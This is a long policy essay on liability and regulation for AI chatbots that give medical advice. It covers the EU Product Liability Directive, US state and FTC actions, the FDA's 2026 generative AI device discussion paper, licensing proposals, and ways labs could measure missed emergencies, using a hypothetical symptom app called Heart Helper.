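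A few rulings have been purely procedural, such as a federal judge's refusal to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Courts can occasionally act before further harm. In April 2026 a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). But his former girlfriend knew who was threatening her and asked for the order. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no such warning that the answer will be wrong.

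### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give European claimants stronger rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A chatbot released before the cutoff could still come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it through a software update, because it would then count as newly on the market. Replacing the underlying model may well qualify as a substantial modification.

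The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even if it runs in the cloud or is free to use. An injured person must prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended purpose, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A disclaimer such as "not for medical use" should therefore protect a lab much less than it does under EU device law.

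But the Directive also states that information is not a product, and a lab could argue that a wrong answer is only information. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

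A chatbot's answer is different because software composes it in response to one person's symptoms. The new Directive covers damage that software causes through its execution, and holds makers responsible for harmful behaviour they did not expect. It is probably best read as covering a chatbot that tells someone with a heart attack to rest, but the Court will have to decide.

A lab could be liable under the Directive in two ways. If the lab offers the chatbot itself, it is the manufacturer. If another company builds an app on the lab's model, the model is a component, and the injured person can sue both companies if the model was defective. In the earlier example, a medicine checker stopped warning about paracetamol after the lab trained its model to refuse more questions. The app's maker would be liable because it had agreed to take updates from the lab. The lab could argue that its model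 was safe in general and that the app's design was at fault, a defence the Directive allows component makers.

Claimants also get help with proof. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules should help a patient who cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They will probably help less in proving that the patient would otherwise have gone to hospital, which is hard but not technically complex.

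The EU Product Liability Directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss. National law still governs negligence. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for separate AI liability rules in February 2025, according to Law360's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*.

### Misleading claims and state chatbot laws

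A government that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, so it avoids the problem of proving causation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has used this approach against DoNotPay, a company selling automated professional advice. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. In 2025 the FTC made the company pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

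State attorneys general are trying something similar against OpenAI on a larger scale. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight states filed on 14 October, after Florida filed one in June. The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, and they include dangerous medical advice among the examples of harm. The states also object to the company's portrayal of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If they win, labs will need better evidence before they advertise safety. But a lab could claim less while its models still gave the same answers, so these laws, like device law, reward companies for keeping quiet about medical uses.

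In September 2025 the FTC also opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The agency can use this power to study an industry and request information that labs don't publish, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. However, the agency did not design the inquiry to measure how often chatbots miss heart attacks.

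Some states have restricted particular uses of AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work, but not to conduct therapy. In California, a law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. California has also barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

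These laws target impersonation, therapy and companionship. A general chatbot that discloses it is an AI and wrongly attributes chest pain to a pulled muscle would probably break none of them.

Federal law could override, or pre-empt, state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so any override has to come from Congress or a successful legal challenge.

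In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law generally bars patients from bringing state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Devices cleared through the easier 510(k) route, as UpDoc was, usually don't get this protection. Someone injured by a general chatbot could therefore be freer to sue than someone injured by a fully approved AI device.

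### Does liability work better than advance approval?

Supporters of liability can argue that it suits general-purpose models better than device approval because nobody has to list every use beforehand. A court looks at one conversation and one injury, and the lab can choose the cheapest effective safeguard. The lab can also release useful updates to patients without waiting for a regulator.

Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knew. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the California cases as a sign that AI litigation has moved from individual complaints to large-scale product cases, in which claimants' lawyers typically demand internal safety evaluations. Legal pressure may already have some effect. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, although it must have started that work earlier.

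This argument depends on victims being able to sue and win, which most may never do. Suppose each of Heart Helper's 240 serious harms a year costs the victim $1 million, but only 5% of victims recover their losses. The company pays $12 million for $240 million of harm. A safeguard that cost $20 million a year and prevented 80% of the harm would save patients $192 million, but would cut the company's damages by only $9.6 million. A company that considered only damages would not install it. (Bad publicity might change its mind.)

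Smaller harms are even less likely to reach court. Heart Helper's safeguard added 19,800 needless referrals a month. At $100 each, they would cost users nearly $2 million, but few people would hire a lawyer over $100. Since a missed heart attack is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit, liability could push labs to send too many people to hospital. Doctors sometimes order unnecessary tests because they fear malpractice suits.

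Courts are also slow. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the coordinated litigation concerns GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that the litigation could continue for years. A verdict could still influence how labs design later models, but it would come too late to protect people using the current ones.

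Liability could even discourage a lab from measuring its errors, because claimants could use a record of missed emergencies against it. A court could remove this disincentive by ruling that a reasonable lab would have measured how often emergencies were missed, but none of the rulings so far has done so.

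## What would give these uses an owner?

Regulators, medical groups and academics have proposed ways to make someone responsible for finding dangerous medical advice without waiting for a lawsuit. The FDA has gone into the most detail, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices published on 18 August 2026. The agency describes ideas it is considering and asks 26 questions about them, but the paper is not guidance.

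### Where chest pain falls on the FDA's two axes

The FDA's two axes are how independently software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first has four levels: giving information without directing anyone to act, giving information that directs someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second runs from limited to severe harm.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain rates high, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat rates lower than autonomously starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

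Other software for chest pain might rate as follows.

| What the software does | Independence | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a score for a patient's long-term risk of heart disease | Directs nobody | Moderate |
| Tells a person at home to rest or to go to hospital | Directs action | Severe |
| Orders a blood test once a doctor approves it | Acts under supervision | Moderate |
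| Decides alone whether to send an ambulance | Fully autonomous | Severe |

A general conversation can move from one level to another. Someone might ask what causes chest pain and, ten messages later, whether to stay at home, so the FDA would assess the course a conversation is likely to take. It would count needless hospital referrals as errors, as well as missed emergencies, because sending everybody to hospital also does harm.

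Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid's axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971. As software becomes more independent, fewer people can catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. That is reasonable, but independence doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. The hypothetical symptom app Heart Helper would have the same place on the grid with or without its safeguard, even though the safeguard cut serious harms from 20 a month to 4. The grid can help the FDA decide how much evidence to ask for, but it can't replace that evidence.

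### An examination for Heart Helper

The FDA compares its approach to testing with the way medicine assesses doctors without examining them on every case they might meet. Because nobody can test every question that people might type into an app, the FDA would test general skills and then confirm that the device works in realistic conditions. This partly answers OpenAI's complaint that the agency evaluates devices disease by disease.

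Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests could cover. A maker would choose the ones relevant to its device. The questions in the second column are examples for Heart Helper.

| Element | What a tester might ask |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does the app call for an ambulance promptly when pain spreads to the arm, even if the user wants reassurance? |
| Staying within its scope | Does it resist pleas and tricks without refusing ordinary questions? |
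| Knowing its limits | Does it admit when it cannot tell? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know which medicines are dangerous together? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask whether the pain began on the stairs? |
| Calculation | Does it notice an impossible pulse reading? |
| Communication | Can a frightened person understand the advice? |
| Consistency | Does the advice stay the same if the user lists the symptoms in a different order? |
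| Performance across groups | Does it work as well for people who write in dialect or read poorly? |
| Acting safely, for agents | Does it wait for a person's approval before doing something irreversible? |

A consistency test might have caught the problem Bean and colleagues found, in which two people described a brain bleed in nearly the same words and got opposite advice.

According to Hall Render, the maker would set its methods and pass marks beforehand. Whoever grades the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and the FDA would expect the same of a language model used as a grader. HealthBench would probably not meet this requirement for an app built on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI created the benchmark and one of its models grades the answers. The FDA acknowledges other weaknesses of public benchmarks, such as questions that a model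 may have seen in training or that may not resemble what patients ask.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run some of the tests and maintain the data. That would spare small companies the expense of building their own tests and let the FDA compare scores between products. But companies would also train for a common test, so somebody would have to keep replacing the questions.

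After these tests the maker would confirm the results in one or more of five ways, listed here from the least to the most rigorous:

1. It runs the device on information from real patients whose cases are over.
2. It tries the device in shadow deployment, alongside normal care.
3. Trained actors play patients and use the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients who use it, sometimes after assigning them at random.

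The FDA says that not every device would need the last of these, but for Heart Helper the others leave out a lot. Shadow deployment has to run alongside existing care, such as a nurses' telephone line, and a person alone at home has none. An actor who has learned the symptoms of a heart attack may describe them better than someone who is having one. Only a study of real users would show how many people follow the advice. The 40% used in the Heart Helper calculation was a guess.

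The FDA also asks what a device should be compared with when a question has no single correct answer. It suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". The second standard would let a device perform worse than almost half of all clinicians. Even that may be too high for people who would otherwise have searched the web, since an app could give much worse advice than a doctor and still give better advice than they would have found. Comparing Heart Helper with what its users would have done without it seems more useful, but is also harder.

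### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

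Innolitics' founder proposed this trade to the FDA's advisers in November 2024 and argues that it would produce better evidence for less money. A study before sale covers one version of a model and one group of patients, and it can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet, whereas monitoring covers the product people are using. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point that a study covers only one version is sound for a product whose underlying model may change every few months.

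The trade moves some of the risk to patients. Suppose it lets Heart Helper's maker start selling six months earlier, without the safeguard, and the app causes 120 serious harms in that time. If the app also prevented 20 a month, as in the earlier calculation, the early start would make no difference overall. If it prevented 95 a month, the early start would prevent 450 more serious harms than it caused. The monitoring methods that the FDA describes mostly examine the app's answers, so the maker couldn't use them to find out which case was true.

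They might not reveal the errors either. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, about ten would concern an emergency. If the app wrongly reassured 5% of patients in an emergency, the clinicians would see no such error in roughly six months out of ten. The maker could use software to pick out conversations that mention danger signs, but that would tend to miss people who describe a heart attack vaguely, whom the app is most likely to get wrong.

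Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, says that FDA guidance already allows evidence gathered after sale to fill some gaps, but that in the firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use such evidence this way. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. Without the power to act quickly on bad results, the agency would have given up pre-sale evidence in return for reports it could do little about.

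Who would do the monitoring is also unsettled. The FDA asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. In an earlier letter, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told the agency that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor these tools once they are in use. It also urged the agency to avoid burdensome mandates.

### A confidential file on the model

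A lab could submit a confidential file about its model to the FDA, which calls this a master file. With the lab's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing its contents. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to every drug maker, but the FDA has to know what is in the capsule.

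A lab's file might describe where the training data came from, known failures in healthcare, and test results for different groups of patients. The FDA could check the file once instead of asking every device maker for information that most don't have.

But a model's behavior varies more from product to product than a capsule's does from drug to drug. In the triage experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, changing only the wording of the case and the form of the answer changed how often models underestimated emergencies. A device maker's instructions, filters and follow-up questions could matter just as much. So the FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, and its maker would still have to prove that it is safe and effective.

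Labs would submit files voluntarily, and the FDA notes that they have limited incentive to disclose. Innolitics suggests that a good file could help a lab win business from device makers. That might persuade a lab with many medical customers to submit one. A lab's lawyers could still worry, because a file that lists supported medical uses looks like evidence that the lab intends its model for medicine. The FDA could reduce that worry by stating how it would treat such files when it judges intended use.

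### What the FDA has left open

The FDA's discussion paper does not clarify which generative functions count as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue of critical importance to many developers. The agency acknowledges only that some or all uses of generative AI in healthcare may fall outside the focus of its oversight. It has therefore used a question about chest pain as an example of high risk without deciding whether it oversees the most popular products that answer it.

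Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't linked positions on the grid to particular amounts of evidence or to the three existing device classes. So Heart Helper's maker can work out that its app rates high on both axes, but not whether the app needs a trial.

The answers could take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance came years after that. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, such as approving the first plans for future changes to AI devices in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorized it to. UpDoc, the insulin app that patients can talk to, may set a similar precedent.

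### More than 500 comments

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* surveyed them, and the advice varied widely. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups had made a similar argument about monitoring in an earlier FDA consultation.

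They are right about the model's accuracy, which a doctor cannot measure one patient at a time. Their argument is weaker when the fault lies in how a clinic uses the device, since only the clinic can discover problems such as an inbox that nobody opens until Monday. A separate brief from the American Medical Association takes a more even position, giving doctors, developers and healthcare organisations different responsibilities, as described in Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026).

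In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to establish first whether each function is legally a device. The Chamber also doesn't want the grid to become a new classification system. If a small difference in wording moved a product into a much more expensive category, companies might design products to avoid that category rather than to reduce risk.

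The Chamber also asks the FDA not to assume that a function is riskier because patients use it. It would judge risk by whether there is an adequate safeguard between the output and the decision. A patient who uses a tool to prepare questions for next week's appointment will see a doctor before deciding. Someone at home who asks for advice about chest pain has nobody to check the answer and no time to find anyone, so that use would rate as dangerous on the Chamber's test too.

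Makers of conventional devices have sometimes asked for less monitoring. In the earlier consultation, according to MedTech Dive, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. By that standard, most language models might need none between updates, even though people keep finding new uses for them.

In a separate letter, the American Hospital Association (AHA) has asked the FDA to remove passages in its wellness guidance that let apps outside device law recommend when to seek more care. This change would reach beyond existing devices by making it harder to defend such advice as mere wellness. The AHA also asks the FDA to make permanent its leniency towards software that gives doctors a single recommendation. The hospitals would tighten the rules for apps that patients use without them but keep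 them lenient for tools their own doctors use, which is at least consistent with the view that a clinician can catch errors.

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates products but not the practice of medicine, and American states license doctors. When the agency's own advisers discussed generative devices, some questioned whether accountability was a matter for the FDA or for device makers and health systems, according to RAPS.

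The doubt probably doesn't rule out the proposal. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, so it has already allowed a machine to do one part of a doctor's job. Authorising a device that accepts any medical question would be a much bigger step, and a court might want Congress to legislate first.

### Should clinical AI need a licence?

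Some academics would go further and license clinical AI roughly as states license doctors. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a licensure framework in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2026. The FDA cites it and a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal among the sources for its competency approach. A viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine* had made a case for licensing in November 2025. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes the viewpoint's argument that general-purpose models used in practice probably already meet the definition of a medical device, yet remain largely unregulated, and that licensing would be more agile.

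A doctor trains, passes exams, practises under supervision and then has to keep up to date. Regulators can restrict what the doctor does or take the licence away. An AI system could go through similar stages, starting with a few tasks under close review, gaining permission for more as evidence accumulated, and losing that permission if an update made it worse.

The main advantage of licensing for the person with chest pain is that it depends on what someone does. People who diagnose patients without a licence usually can't escape the law by saying they don't practise medicine. If legislators applied the same principle to software, a disclaimer would no longer determine whether a general assistant needed approval to assess symptoms.

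Exams are a weak point, since models' exam scores in the Bean experiment had little to do with how well their users did. Doctors' exams work partly because everyone who sits them shares abilities that nobody needs to test, such as noticing that a patient looks grey and asking a colleague about it. A model may pass without having those abilities. The Chamber has a related objection to the FDA's version. It thinks the term "competency" implies general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks.

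The legal scholar Nicholson Price would deal with part of this by having developers test medical AI with minimal oversight from clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) explains his reasoning, which is that relying on constant oversight limits the use of medical AI where clinicians are scarce. Experts would spot-check products once they were on the market. A test without a doctor present is closer to home use than one in which a cardiologist corrects the answers, but it would still have to include ordinary users.

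Discipline is harder to copy. When a state suspends a family doctor, other doctors can take the patients, but if a regulator suspended an assistant that 300 million people a week ask about their health, many of them would have nowhere else to go that night. The regulator might hesitate, and the lab would know it. Suspending one function, such as advice on how urgently someone needs care, and having the assistant tell people to call a doctor or an ambulance would be better, but it could cause millions of needless referrals during the suspension.

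Licensing also requires someone to hold the licence. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it privately, and there may be no company left to supervise. In the United States, the states issue medical licences, so each state's medical board could require different tests, and few boards employ people who could evaluate a language model. A lab might respond by blocking health questions in the stricter states.

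### Britain's shared responsibility

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, favours sharing responsibility among the companies that make a tool, the organisations that use it and the clinicians who rely on it. This resembles the American Medical Association's position. It also builds on England's two safety standards, which already divide safety duties between makers and healthcare organisations.

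Shared responsibility suits a case like an AI scribe leaving chest tightness out of a note, because the supplier, the practice and the GP can each prevent some omissions. But each may rely on the others to do it. If the supplier assumes that GPs catch 90% of omissions, and the GPs assume that the supplier has already dealt with them, the practice may have a written safety case while 400 major omissions a month go into its records. Somebody has to be responsible for the combined result. The practice should probably be responsible for its own patients, and the supplier for patterns across practices.

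When someone uses a general assistant for medical advice at home, no healthcare organisation or clinician shares responsibility, and the lab that made the assistant may not count as the maker of a medical tool. The shared-responsibility model could cover this use only if its duties also applied to companies whose products people predictably use for medical advice, however those products are labelled.

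### What the labs could change themselves

A frontier lab could add cumulative harm in medicine to its safety framework. The lab would then estimate how many serious injuries a model's advice might cause across all its users in a year, as well as whether the model could contribute to a single disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their frameworks to stay focused on the most extreme risks. A separate health framework with its own committee would preserve that focus and still cover cumulative harm, as long as the committee could hold back a release.

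The lab would have to be careful about what it counted, because a limit on total harms could block a safer model for having more users. Suppose the framework blocked any model expected to cause more than 100 serious harms a month. If users behaved as Heart Helper's figures suggest, an assistant that handled a million symptom conversations a month and wrongly reassured 20% of people with emergencies would cause 80 serious harms, so it would be allowed. One that handled 100 million and wrongly reassured 1% would cause 400 and be blocked, although it would be a twentieth as likely to wrongly reassure someone with an emergency.

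A limit on the error rate would avoid that result. The number of users could instead determine how thoroughly a lab had to measure the rate. An assistant used by a few thousand people might need only a standard test, while one used by hundreds of millions would need regular studies of real conversations. The lab would also have to estimate the benefits, because an assistant that causes 400 serious harms a month may also prevent 2,000.

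The other change would be to share reports of harm with health regulators, who could then match conversations held by labs to patients seen in hospitals. Even in the EU, where a lab may have to report a death, the report goes to the AI Office, not to the authority that supervises medical devices. ECRI's reporting network collects reports from hospitals.

Some American users have already connected their medical records to ChatGPT. With their consent, OpenAI could compare what the assistant advised with what doctors diagnosed over the following week. If a million of these users each had one conversation about symptoms, Heart Helper's rates would imply 10,000 emergencies and 500 people wrongly reassured, which is plenty to estimate the error rate. This would be far better evidence than a benchmark, although people who connect their records may be more careful about their health than most, and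 anyone who died at home would be missing from the hospital data.

Fear of lawsuits may still discourage OpenAI from looking. In 2005, Congress passed a law that keeps safety reports out of most lawsuits if hospitals or other healthcare providers prepare them for approved patient safety organisations. The law doesn't cover chatbot developers, because they aren't healthcare providers. Congress could extend similar protection to labs that share their findings, while still letting patients use the conversation itself as evidence.

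### Which uses would be covered, and who would pay?

| Proposal | Uses it would help with | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| FDA competency testing | Health-branded chatbots and other devices; general chatbots only if the FDA treats them as devices | The device maker; patients too, if the evidence comes after sale |
| Master file | Devices built on another company's model | The lab |
| Licensing by conduct | General chatbots, and doctors' use of them without approval | The lab; users, if it blocks health questions |
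| Shared responsibility | Tools and agents in hospitals and clinics | Makers, healthcare organisations and clinicians |
| A cumulative limit in labs' frameworks | General chatbots, at home or on a doctor's phone | The lab |
| Shared incident reports | Any use in which somebody notices the harm | Labs, hospitals and regulators |

A large company could afford to find these errors. If a lab's model wrongly reassures users in about 1% of emergencies, the lab would need roughly 1,500 emergencies to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. If one symptom conversation in 100 is an emergency, clinicians would have to read 150,000 conversations to find that many. At a minute each, that is 2,500 hours, or about 15 full-time clinicians for a month. At $150 an hour, it would cost $375,000.

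The required sample size doesn't depend on how many users a product has. For Heart Helper, with a million conversations a month, a monthly check would cost about 38 cents per conversation, which might be more than the app earns. For a general assistant with 100 million conversations a month, it would cost less than half a cent per conversation. Device law currently puts the duty to measure on Heart Helper's maker, whose cost per conversation would be a hundred times higher.
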